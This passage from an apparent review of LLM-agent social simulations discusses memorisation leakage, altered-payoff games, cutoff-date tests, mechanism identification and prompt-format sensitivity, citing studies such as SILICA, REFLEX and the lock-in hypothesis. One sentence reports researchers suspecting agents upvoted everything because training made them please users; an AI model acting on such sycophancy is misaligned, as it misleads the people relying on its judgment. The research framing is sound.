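Bin Tareaf made a related mistake with the naming game, but then caught it. Six models settled on a name by the fiftieth interaction, the earliest point at which the program could register a convention. In the five with complete records, the first twenty pairs all agreed on the first of the ten names. Bin Tareaf at first concluded from this that the agents were retrieving a known outcome.

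However, every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the program had replaced any unreadable answer with the first name. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order and replaced unreadable answers with random names, the five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree. Their shared preference still led them to the same name, but the instant agreement had come from the fixed order and the first-name replacements.

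### Changing the payoffs

A stricter test changes the rules so that the remembered answer gives a lower payoff. Three out of ten models, including Qwen3-32B, kept defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma after defection no longer raised their payoff.

SILICA's most precise test of this kind uses the ultimatum game, with 100 points to divide. In the usual game, the responder always earns more by accepting, yet people often reject offers of 30 or less. In the altered game, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting. An agent that maximizes its points should reject anything below 40, while one that follows the usual human pattern should reject offers up to about 30 and accept the rest, so only offers in the thirties distinguish the two.

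In Bin Tareaf's first version, each model answered its own offers, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf then gave the responders nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each.

An overall score would hide whether an agent was applying the remembered rule. Such an agent would correctly refuse 10, 20, 25 and 30 and correctly accept 40, 45 and 50, so it would score 7 out of 9 despite getting 33 and 37 wrong. An agent that refused everything would score 6 out of 9, higher than the median model.

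Only one model, R1-Distill, put the boundary in the right place. It is also the only one of the twelve trained specifically to reason. It refused offers of up to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. The other eleven failed in different ways:

- Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points.
- Two models raised their threshold but not to the right place, two lowered it, and three left it where it was.
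- Three had no clear threshold in the altered game. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have paid 40.

Bin Tareaf considers Qwen3-32B the clearest case of a memorised boundary. This is plausible but uncertain, because the model showed no such boundary in the ordinary game, where a memorised one should fit best. Qwen3-8B can't have been copying the human result, since people often refuse such low offers. It seems not to have responded to the amounts at all. A model can therefore fail this test because of leakage, poor calculation or insensitivity to the situation, and an average rejection rate would not distinguish between these causes.

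A model that passes this test may still not behave like people. R1-Distill's choices show that it calculated in this game, but its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was still outside the human range. People given the altered game might not put their boundary at exactly 40. All twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so stronger models may behave differently.

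### Studies newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a result that was unpublished when its training data ended. The largest comparison of GPT-4's predictions with human experiments, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), relies on this. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In such experiments, different groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. GPT-4 simulated the answers of people in each group, and the researchers took the difference between groups as its predicted effect.

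*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects over a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have seen. The 2026 version also found high correlations for studies not published or posted publicly by the cutoff. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of human participants in the research.

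If GPT-4 had been repeating memorised results, it should have done worse on studies that were not in its training data. It did not, which is strong evidence that memory of particular results does not explain its accuracy. But new experiments often test ideas that are already in the literature. A model trained on decades of research on party loyalty may correctly predict that voters will favour a policy more when their own party endorses it, even if the experiment took place last month. That is a legitimate way to forecast, but it would be circular to cite the prediction as new evidence that party loyalty works this way. A more revealing test would use new experiments whose results contradicted the published literature, because a model that relied on the literature should get those wrong.

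The correlation also gives little information about the size of effects. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes, as the agents did in Ling and colleagues' test of Putnam's theory. Here too, either leakage or excessive uniformity could be the cause.

A test based on a cutoff date also may not be valid for later models. Their training data may include the studies that were new to GPT-4, as well as articles about how well GPT-4 predicted the results, so testing them requires newer experiments.

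### Telling the model what year it is

Researchers who simulate the past can't use new studies, because the model's training data usually covers what happened next. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, address this by telling GPT-4.1 that it is answering a survey on a given date and adding, "Do not reference or rely on any events or developments that occurred afterwards." They used 200 personas drawn from a Federal Reserve survey to extend a human experiment on inflation expectations from ten rounds in 2018–23 to more than fifty, going back to 1990.

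To check whether the instruction worked, Wu and colleagues asked the personas whether they knew of six major events, shortly before and shortly after each one. None of the personas knew of the September 11 attacks in August 2001, and all of them did in October 2001. The pattern was the same for the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. In January 2020, 5% knew of the Covid-19 pandemic, which is plausible given the early news reports. Wu and colleagues conclude that their design prevents hindsight bias.

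The check supports a weaker conclusion, that the model can play someone who doesn't know about the attacks. The question names the event, so the model needs to know when the attacks happened to answer "no" for August and "yes" for October. The right answers therefore depend on the knowledge that the instruction is supposed to shut out. That knowledge may still influence how the model plays the role, even when it answers these questions correctly.

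A better check would look for effects of hindsight without mentioning the event. For example, researchers could ask personas set in early 2021 to forecast inflation and see whether they anticipated the coming surge better than real households did. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, expectations rose and fell almost one for one with those of people in the Federal Reserve survey, and since 1990 they correlated at 0.84 with another long-running survey of consumers. This is evidence against a large hindsight effect, since the people surveyed didn't know the future. But newspapers report the results of such surveys, so the model may have learned what people expected in each year. Telling it to ignore later events might not remove that knowledge, because some of it was already public at the time.

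There is better evidence that the model was not simply repeating the human experiment. In slides on the project, Wu and colleagues compared how strongly simulated and real people responded to three kinds of information in each round. The correlation between the two was 0.62 for past inflation and 0.71 for the Federal Reserve's inflation target, but −0.24 for its inflation forecast. A model that was repeating the study should have matched the human responses to all three.

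The method depends most heavily on the instruction when researchers give agents real inflation figures from after the supposed survey date. Wu and colleagues regard this as an advantage over human surveys, because the figures can't have influenced the agents' earlier answers. If the figures were in the model's training data and affected those answers, the advantage disappears. Estimates from this version correlated at only 0.54 with those from the ordinary version, although the overall conclusion was the same. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from successfully keeping the figures out of the earlier answers.

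The slides also mention that the agents may have known about the 2% inflation target, which could explain a weaker pattern in the longer series. The target had been public since 2012, so this knowledge would not be hindsight. But many households may never have heard of it, and an instruction about dates does not make an agent as uninformed as the person it plays.

### From knowing a result to causing it

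A model's knowledge can produce a simulated result only if the agents act on it and their actions combine into that result. REFLEX, a November 2026 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues that compares models' predictions with their simulations, shows how often this does not happen.

A model's score on REFLEX is the share of results in the human direction minus the share in the opposite direction. The best model, GLM-5.3, predicted about 28 of the 30 effects correctly and reversed about two. When its agents acted out the same situations, about 20 effects went in the human direction, six were reversed and four disappeared, so its score was much lower, at 0.453. All eight models scored 0.37 to 0.51 lower when simulating than when predicting.

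In one of the experiments, the model correctly predicted that people are more likely to upvote an online comment that already has an upvote. In one run, twelve agents then read a comment about longer library hours, which started with a score of 0, +1 or −1. All twelve upvoted it every time, so the starting vote had no effect on their behaviour. Zheng and colleagues suspect that training to please users made the models upvote everything.

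Zheng and colleagues also deliberately leaked information to GLM-5.3's agents. When the agents received historical material about classic studies, the score was 0.413, slightly below the original. When they received the model's own prediction, the score rose to 0.520, or roughly one more experiment matching the direction of the human result and one fewer reversing it. Neither change was statistically significant. By contrast, rewording the general role instructions produced scores from 0.220 to 0.593.

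SILICA also suggests that its agents were not just reciting known results. People contribute less to a shared pot as the rounds go by, a textbook finding that only one of the eleven models with complete data reproduced. Seven ended up contributing more than at the start. Some of the models may not have learned the finding, but agents reciting it would have reduced their contributions.

A model's knowledge of a result is therefore weak evidence that leakage produced the same result in a simulation. Leakage may still affect a particular simulation, because REFLEX scores are averages and the experiments varied widely. In three of them, the agents' behavior shifted in the same direction as people's in every run on every model. The scores can't show whether the agents responded to the situation as people do or acted on what was in their training data.

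The deliberate leak is similarly limited because GLM-5.3 had already learned most of the answers, so repeating them could make little difference even if that knowledge was already affecting its agents. REFLEX also doesn't tell agents the expected outcome and shows them only what is happening around them. In Ling and colleagues' simulation, the prompts asked agents how trust affected their willingness to cooperate, which gives a model far more opportunity to apply a theory.

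To prove that the human results were attainable, Zheng and colleagues told GLM-5.3 how each environment worked and had it write fixed rules for the agents. Simulations with these rules scored 0.853, almost the same as the score for the model's predictions. Part of the improvement may come from the extra information about the environments. But a model that can hardly act out an effect may still use what it knows to write rules that produce it, so researchers who let a model design their agents' behaviour have reason to worry about leakage even if its role-playing seems unaffected.

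The number of steps between cause and outcome may matter too. Zheng and colleagues graded each experiment on this from 1, where one action settles the outcome, to 4, where the outcome depends on strategy or on changes that build up over time. Simulations matched the human direction less often as the grade rose, but only for effects the model had predicted correctly. The researchers assigned the grades by hand, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, leakage is more likely to affect results that depend on a single answer from each agent, as in a simulated survey, than results that emerge over many rounds of interaction.

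The most direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training text included the theory. Researchers could perhaps do this for an obscure experiment by removing a few papers. To exclude Putnam's theory, they would also have to remove much of what people have written about neighbours, clubs and trust, and the resulting model might no longer simulate people well.

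## Unvalidated mechanisms: the right outcome from the wrong process

A simulation can give a wrong explanation of a social pattern even if its agents change their minds as people do and the relevant theory was absent from the model's training data. A mechanism is the process by which individual behaviour and interaction produce a social outcome, and very different mechanisms can produce the same outcome.

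Imagine a new product spreading through two towns. In the imitation town, households buy it because their neighbours have. If F is the share of households that own the product, new purchases depend on how many owners there are to copy and how many households are left to copy them:

rate of new purchases = q × F × (1 − F)

Here q is the strength of imitation. Ownership rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, along an S-shaped curve:

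F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q(t − m)))

where m is the date at which half the households own the product.

In the price town, households ignore their neighbours. The price falls steadily, and each household buys when it drops to the most that household will pay. Most of these limits are middling, and a few are very high or very low. If they follow a logistic distribution (a bell shape much like the normal distribution) with the right spread, ownership follows exactly the same formula.

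A researcher could distinguish the two towns by intervening, but not from sales totals, however accurate. If households could no longer see what their neighbours own, purchases would stop in the imitation town and continue in the price town. If the price stopped falling, the reverse would happen. A company choosing between a referral scheme and a price cut would need to know whether imitation or price was driving purchases.

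### What researchers compare with people

Validating a simulation means checking it against evidence about real people for its intended use. Researchers compare at least four different things, and a simulation can do well on one and badly on another.

Believability is the easiest thing to check, because someone can read the agents' transcripts and judge whether they sound human. But *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* points out that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. In the price town, a language model could write a believable chat between neighbours before every purchase, whatever rule determined the purchase.

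Matching outcomes is harder because the whole group has to reproduce a known pattern, such as the S-shaped curve. But a match still doesn't let us tell the two towns apart.

Individual behaviour matches when agents do what the corresponding people do, in the same order and about as often. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) describes a simulated classroom that reproduced the known result that pupils' expressive ability matters most for how much attention the teacher gives them. But only 1.8% of the simulated pupils who began with little attention moved up to the high-attention group, compared with 16.6% of real ones. The paper describes this gap as acceptable in an experiment meant to isolate a mechanism. That may be fair for studying who gets attention, but not for studying how pupils gain or lose it.

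For causal claims, the most important test is whether agents respond to an intervention as people do, because mechanisms that produce the same outcome usually differ in what would change it. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) recommends this kind of test. It varies how much information agents see and what they learn about other users' behaviour, and keeps everything else constant. To make the comparison, researchers also need to know how people respond to the same change.

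Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers had checked their simulations. Their database search in March 2025 found 209 papers. After following up references and excluding unsuitable work, they kept 35 studies in which LLM agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessments, such as asking crowd-workers whether a conversation seems human or arguing that a result resembles a familiar social pattern, and 15 of the 22 used no other kind of validation. In some studies a language model did the judging, which is circular if it misrepresents human behaviour in the same way as the model being judged.

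Most of the 35 studies also reported only one run, so readers can't tell whether the same agents would produce the same result again. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a fairly simple simulation cost $5 to run on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000. At their prices for GPT-4.1, the same runs would cost $100,000, though the review gives half a million, apparently in error.

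One person classified all the papers, so another reader might get slightly different counts. Roughly half of the studies used some objective evidence from outside the simulation, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress over older agent-based models. Their more serious complaint is that the evidence often concerned the wrong thing. Showing that agents' posts read like real posts helps little if the simulation is about feed algorithms. Evidence about how users share posts, react to what they see and form ties would be more relevant. The same standard applies to Larooij and Törnberg's own simulated social media platform, whose agents would need to follow and repost as real users do. According to the 2026 position paper *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, there is still no agreed procedure for such checks.

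### Three explanations for one result

Suppose a simulated village has to pay for a shared well, and 80% of the agents contribute. Another 2026 position paper, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, distinguishes three possible explanations for results of this kind:

- Retrieval from training: the model has read that villagers contribute to wells.
- Compliance with the prompt: the persona calls each villager community-minded, and the agent acts accordingly.
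- Effects of interaction: agents see others contribute and decide to join in.

These explanations can combine in any proportion and still give 80%, so a good match with real villages doesn't show which of them produced the result. The paper accepts that GPT-4 has predicted the results of human experiments well, but argues that simulations still need an identification strategy before they can replace human evidence. This term from economics means a reason, beyond good fit, for attributing a result to one cause rather than another.

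To separate the explanations, researchers have to remove one possible cause at a time. With invented numbers, the village might look like this:

| | Agents see others' choices | Agents don't see others' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Persona says "community-minded" | 80% | 72% |
| Persona doesn't | 45% | 44% |

Interaction adds eight points when the persona contains the phrase but only one when it doesn't, so interaction mainly amplifies the prompt. The remaining 44% could come from retrieval or a general tendency to be helpful. Changing the payoffs so that the well is a bad investment would help distinguish agents that repeat a familiar story from agents that respond to the situation.

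Researchers have tried each of these steps separately. Jang and colleagues removed interaction by using monologues, and Bin Tareaf's benchmark used altered games that penalized remembered answers. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how social norms form among agents, varied the prompt. The standard prompt included a number for each agent's tendency to cooperate. One alternative dropped the number but kept a verbal description, and another removed the tendency altogether. The size of the effect depended on the language model.

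Even when interaction clearly has an effect in a simulation, that effect has been shown only among language models. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) asks whether conventions among LLM agents reflect real social dynamics or patterns learned from training text. Both may contribute, as in the naming game, where interaction amplified small biases that each agent already had.

### The Bass model with conversations

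Rule-based models make this kind of test easy. Frank Bass's 1969 model of how products spread adds advertising to the imitation formula:

rate of new purchases = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

Here p is the influence of advertising and other mass media, and q is the influence of imitation. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, when half the households own the product, new buyers are appearing at a rate of 4.25% of all households per year. Doubling q raises this to 8%. Changing q alone therefore shows what imitation contributes in the model.

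In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell imagine rebuilding this model with 100 LLM agents, among them an enthusiast called Novy and a cautious traditionalist called Stony. They work through the decisions a modeller would face, but don't run the simulation.

A step in the Bass model often represents a year, but a conversation lasts minutes. Either one chat between Novy and Stony has to represent a year of contact, or the simulation has to generate an enormous amount of conversation. Without instructions, the two may use that one chat to talk about the weather and never mention the product. The modeller therefore tells them to evaluate the product within, say, ten rounds, which makes it far more prominent than it would be in a real friendship.

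The agents need a way to make decisions. A rule such as "buy after seeing six adverts" would work, but then their conversations would have no effect on the decision. Without a rule, the decision depends on how the model interprets everything in the prompt. Stony also has to stay recognisably cautious while changing at a believable pace over the years, and there is no established way to set that pace.

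The simulation gives the modeller an adoption curve and a lot of dialogue. If the curve is too steep, the modeller has no parameter q to lower. They can rewrite the personas, the memory or the instructions, but each of these changes may alter several things at once. Stony's transcript may include an account of how Novy won him over, but the monologues showed that an agent might have changed its answer without Novy.

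The thought experiment is a good argument that realistic dialogue can hide a mechanism, but it makes the simpler model look safer than it is. Somebody who fitted the Bass model to the price town would find strong imitation where there was none. The parameter q has a clear meaning inside the model, but nothing in the town has to correspond to it. Zeng and colleagues also say that the LLM version has no clear experimental levers, which seems too pessimistic, since a researcher can add or remove a single sentence and compare the results. They rate LLM agents as weak for explanation but see better uses in mock trials, training and role play, where the purpose is the conversation itself.

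### Agents with nothing at stake

Some critics think that for certain subjects the mechanism can't exist among LLM agents at all. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue this about cooperation, bargaining and the punishment of people who break norms. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Cooperation and bargaining exist only where an agent could do better for itself by acting against the others.
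2. An agent can do better or worse only if it has something at stake.
3. A language model learned to predict text about other people's gains and losses, and it bears none of the consequences of the interactions it simulates.
4. LLM agents can therefore describe cooperation and bargaining but cannot really engage in them.

The first premise is close to how game theorists define a social dilemma, but the second is harder to apply consistently. Downes and colleagues describe the households in Schelling's segregation model as crude but "interested". Yet each household is a threshold rule in a computer program, and nothing good or bad happens to it. If a written rule can give a household an interest, it is unclear why a written goal can't do the same for an LLM agent that reliably acts on it.

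Downes and colleagues reply that a number in a prompt is a stake only if it persists and limits what the agent can do later. They distinguish such lasting consequences from having an objective and from learning through experience. They suspect that learning through experience is what matters, and they think training on text doesn't provide it. But Schelling's households don't learn from experience either, and Downes and colleagues concede that a model with fixed weights could in principle pursue an objective.

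A simulation may not need to have the property it represents, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anything wet. A simulation of cooperation may only need agents whose choices depend on the payoffs as people's choices do. Researchers can test whether they do without deciding whether the agents have real interests.

The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Downes and colleagues cite a study in which the original Llama-3-8B had a stronger cooperative tendency than the version trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the tendency comes from human text and not from training in helpfulness, but the study covers one pair of models and one game. Downes and colleagues also cite reasoning models that free-ride in public goods games, leaving others to pay for a shared benefit. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that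 contributions in a similar game were near zero when agents were told to maximise final earnings. If agents defect when defecting earns them more, their behaviour gives little sign that they lack a stake, though Downes and colleagues can say that these agents are following stated incentives without having any of their own.

Downes and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment with 540 agents on three models. Groups of four drew on a shared store for eight rounds, and each agent could take up to 36 units per round. For some agents, taking units had no lasting effect. Others started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 units per round and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. To last eight rounds, they had to take about 13.75 units per round, since 50 + 8 × 13.75 − 8 × 20 = 0. A third set received only the story. After the game, the surviving agents said how much they would take for each amount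 the others might take.

The reserve changed these plans for two of the three models. When others took little, Llama 4 Maverick's agents planned to take 12.1 fewer units with a reserve than without one, and Amazon Nova Pro's planned to take 8.8 fewer. No agent planned to take the maximum every time, whereas about 30% of people free-ride in a related game. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve ran out of it. The 13 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that ran out had averaged only 13.4 units per round, slightly too few to survive. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were following the cooperative story in the prompt instead of the actual payoffs.

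However, the pilot contained no dilemma, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge. The program granted every request in full and the store could not collapse, so greed could not hurt anyone. Agents also gained nothing by taking more than they needed to survive, so the absence of free riders is unsurprising. The reserve added extra arithmetic and regular feedback as well as consequences, and any of these may have changed the agents' plans. All agents in a condition had the same prompt, which may be why they behaved so alike. The bankruptcies are more informative, because the rules gave these agents a real need that they failed to meet, but poor arithmetic could also explain them.

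*AI Agents Alone* instead attributes simulations' failures to environments that lack realistic rules, incentives and information. The pilot's environment was also poor by that standard, so the pilot can't show which explanation is right. A better test would make agents' choices affect one another, give the agents varied personas, and include a version in which the program tracks a reserve but nobody drops out.

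The argument gives a reason to worry that a simulated group may cooperate because its agents were trained on text that praises cooperation. If so, the group might not react to new payoffs as people would. The argument doesn't establish that LLM agents can't cooperate. Downes and colleagues exempt conventions, the spread of products and opinions, and language change, for which they think a good text predictor may be enough.

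### Adding one cause at a time

Liu and colleagues turn a proposed mechanism into a single sentence and add it to every agent's profile. They compare the result with a baseline that has the same model, profiles and starting conditions but lacks the sentence, and they repeat the comparison with different models and phrasings. The effect of the sentence is the average difference:

effect = average of (outcome with the sentence − outcome without it)

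The main example simulates a block of 32 homes in mid-century America over ten years. At the start, 30% of the households are Black. The program refills vacant homes in pairs, with one white household and one Black one. The outcome is the gap between the percentages of white and Black households that leave in each half-year. The table shows seven of the nine conditions, averaged over twelve combinations of model and wording.

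| What the added sentence expresses | White households leaving (%) | Black households leaving (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Dislike of being in the minority | 11.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Dislike of living beside unlike families | 12.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Attraction to one's own group | 8.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Expectation that similar neighbours will leave | 10.4 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
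| Wish for children to grow up among different kinds of people | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Warmer feelings after meeting new neighbours | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Four different motives widened the gap. Attraction to one's own group and the expectation that neighbours will leave produced almost the same gap, though they might call for different remedies. A campaign to calm rumours could reduce the expectation but would do little about the attraction. The two motives differed in the individual moves they produced. When agents expected neighbours to leave, many more Black households left as well, and departures came earlier, in period 7.1 on average compared with 10.6 in the baseline.

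Such records can also show that a proposed process never happened. The sentence about meeting neighbours represents the theory that contact reduces prejudice. Agents given this sentence directed 34% of their actions towards neighbours, down from 43% in the baseline, so the run provides little evidence about what more contact would do. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, of cooperation spreading from partner to partner, contributions could change in the first round, before anyone had seen a partner's choice, so copying can't explain that change. A researcher who looked only at the final contributions might have missed this.

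The method shows how a sentence in the prompt changes LLM agents' behavior, but much of that change may be compliance with the prompt. An agent told that its family dislikes living beside different families will presumably be more inclined to move. Retrieval from training data may also contribute. All agents received the same sentence about attraction to one's own group, and Black households started out surrounded mostly by white households. If agents acted only on the sentence and their surroundings, Black departures should have risen more, at least early on. Instead, white departures rose by half and Black departures barely changed.

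This isn't proof, because the block's composition changed during the run and the households had other information. But a model trained on accounts of white flight from American cities might well produce the same asymmetry. Replacing the racial labels with invented groups would help separate the two explanations. Liu and colleagues limit their causal claims to the simulated worlds and propose using the method to screen explanations before testing them against human evidence.

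### Replication followed by new predictions

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) start from human experiments. They add components to an agent, which are extra questions the model answers before acting, until groups of agents reproduce known results. They then use the same design to predict what would happen in new conditions.

Their first target was a 2016 experiment by Jillian Jordan and colleagues on punishment by observers. A player who had $10 gave nothing to another player, and an observer could pay $2 to take $6 from the selfish player. In a later game, people sent more money to observers who had punished, and those observers were in fact more trustworthy.

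GPT-4o agents without personas punished in every case, so there was no variation to study. Adding personas produced variation, but agents in the later game still trusted punishers and non-punishers about equally. Cross and colleagues then added a question about what kind of person the partner was and how they might respond. With this question, agents sent punishers 22% more.

The second target was a 2014 experiment on gossip and exclusion. People in groups of four could contribute to a shared fund. In some rounds they could also gossip by passing on notes about other players, and in others they could both gossip and vote to exclude someone. The design from the punishment study reproduced the rise in cooperation from gossip, but not the further rise when exclusion was possible. Agents reproduced that further rise only when they were also asked about the best strategy for their long-term earnings.

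Cross and colleagues conclude that the extra components are necessary to reproduce the human results. This is true of these GPT-4o agents but is weak evidence about how people think. The question about the partner directs the agent's attention to what the experiment is about, so it may work as a hint. Researchers who keep adding components until the result appears are also likely to find some combination that works. GPT-4o's training data very probably included descriptions of both experiments. The second study needed a new component, which shows that a design that had passed one test didn't fully carry over to a closely related one.

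The new predictions are more valuable because Cross and colleagues could not adjust the agents to fit human results they did not have yet. When observers knew their punishment would stay private, they punished much less, though many still did. Cross and colleagues take this to mean that people punish both for their reputation and from moral conviction. They also predict that a discussion before each round will raise contributions.

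If human experiments confirmed these predictions, the agents would gain some credibility, though perhaps less than it seems. Psychologists had already debated whether bystanders punish for the sake of reputation, and experimenters have known for decades that discussion makes people more cooperative in such games. GPT-4o could have learned to expect both effects from its training text. For now, it is only a hypothesis that people would punish less in private, as GPT-4o did.

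### The lock-in hypothesis

Mechanisms that would take years to unfold in society are the hardest to validate. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues propose that chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them with an air of authority, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. Eventually the population would settle on a narrow set of possibly false beliefs that contrary evidence could hardly change. Qiu and colleagues support this with a formal model, a simulation and an analysis of chat logs, each concerning a different part of the claim.

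#### The formal model

A chatbot and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number from noisy observations. The chatbot combines the users' estimates, weighting each by λ₁. Each user then weights the chatbot's estimate by λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself.

The users' mistake is to treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimates. They count the same observations again, become more confident and report back to the chatbot, which passes on their added confidence. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old information by

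(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is less than 1, the echoes fade and new observations lead everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, the echoes grow faster than new evidence arrives, and the group becomes certain of an estimate formed early on. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

The model proves that lock-in follows if people double-count in this way and trust is high enough, but it gives no evidence that people do double-count. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking counteracts lock-in. The word "false" also overstates the theorem, which shows only that the final estimate will not be exactly right. The estimate averages early observations from many users, whose errors the model assumes to be independent, so it could be quite close to the truth.

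#### The simulation

Qiu and colleagues ran 100 agents on GPT-4.1-Nano, with one more agent on the same model as a trusted authority. Each of the 100 held a belief in words, based on real posts from a Reddit forum for debate. There were four topics:

- whether public discourse had become stupider since Donald Trump's first election
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether *Citizens United*, a Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
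- whether people will remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals by not retiring

In every round, the authority read all the agents' beliefs and broadcast a combined statement. Each agent then updated its belief according to a trust level the researchers had assigned, such as "high trust". GPT-4.1 scored each belief from 0 to 1. Opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. On Ginsburg, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

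Convergence is what the hypothesis predicts, but the move to an extreme is puzzling. Suppose each agent moves a fraction α of the way from its own position x towards the group's average m:

new position = x + α(m − x)

The differences between agents shrink, but the average of the new positions is still m, so a group that starts around 0.5 should end around 0.5. The formal model doesn't predict that agents will move to the extremes either, since its consensus is a weighted average of what people observed. Something else must have pushed the agents towards 0.9. The authority may have favoured the more popular side, the wording may have become stronger each time a model rewrote it, or GPT-4.1-Nano may have been biased towards one view of Ginsburg.

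That last possibility bears on the premise that training text did not supply the result. All the agents and the authority ran on one model, so drift towards its default view would look like lock-in. The simulation also does little to satisfy the premise that agents persist and change as people do. Their trust came from the prompt. They also had to consult the same source and reconsider the same question in every round, whereas real users can ignore a chatbot, ask a friend or lose interest.

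The simulated process also differs from the one in the hypothesis. In the hypothesis, a company retrains a chatbot on data from people whom earlier versions have influenced. In the simulation, the authority reads the latest beliefs without any retraining. The agents don't encounter new evidence either, so the simulation can show agreement but not resistance to evidence, which is an essential part of lock-in.

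The simulation does better on robustness to design choices. The move to an extreme held across eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs, although how often agents adopted hedged positions depended on the language model. But these runs all kept the feedback loop, so a more informative comparison would use an authority that broadcasts statements without reading the agents' beliefs. If the agents still ended near 0.9, feedback could not be the reason.

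#### The chat logs

The third source of evidence is WildChat, a set of real users' conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 of these conversations, spanning roughly a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied these were, mainly for concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They then looked for sudden bends in the trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it.

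On Qiu and colleagues' main measure of diversity, the trend turned downwards at all three version updates they could examine. The overall trends were less consistent, as the diversity of concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was the main measure.

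The chat logs are the only part of the work that comes from observing people, and they don't measure beliefs. Someone who switches from asking a chatbot about religion to asking about tax forms makes the messages less varied without changing any belief. A new version of the chatbot may also differ in ways unrelated to training on recent human data, such as being better at particular tasks. The logs also don't confirm the simulation, because it measured positions on a single question, while the logs measure the range of subjects people raise.

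Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They want simulations in which agents receive new evidence as well as the authority's opinion, and they also want randomised experiments with people. They suggest, for example, a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for some users and not others, which would let researchers measure the effect on people's beliefs directly.

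## Findings that depend on prompts and design choices

The inference from simulated people to real ones depends on four premises, the last of which is that the result still holds when researchers change design details the theory doesn't specify. A result can depend on the prompt in two ways, and each needs a different check.

Some prompts instruct agents to produce the result being studied, as in the fake news simulation that told its agents to show confirmation bias. Deleting the instruction reveals the problem, but rewording it may not. *The PIMMUR Principles* changed five words in each version of that prompt, and agents with the instruction still believed the false story more often than agents without it.

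Other results change with details that aren't part of the theory, such as whether a persona is written as a paragraph or a list. These effects don't come from an instruction that the researcher could delete, and the researcher may not know the detail matters until somebody varies it.

### One persona in three formats

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026) varied the format of the persona, the description of the game and the layout of the record of earlier rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the game, two players choose ten times whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The researchers ran each condition 30 times on each of four models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

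Ye, Cao and colleagues wrote the same persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table. Each version described a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and adapts. On GPT-5.2, pairs of agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than pairs given the paragraph. In an October follow-up, reported in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), the same researchers found cooperation rates of 98.2% with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list.

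A researcher who wrote the prompt as a paragraph could report that self-interested agents almost always cooperate, while a colleague who wrote it as a list could report that self-interest destroys cooperation. Repeating the experiment would not reveal the disagreement, because each would use the same format again.

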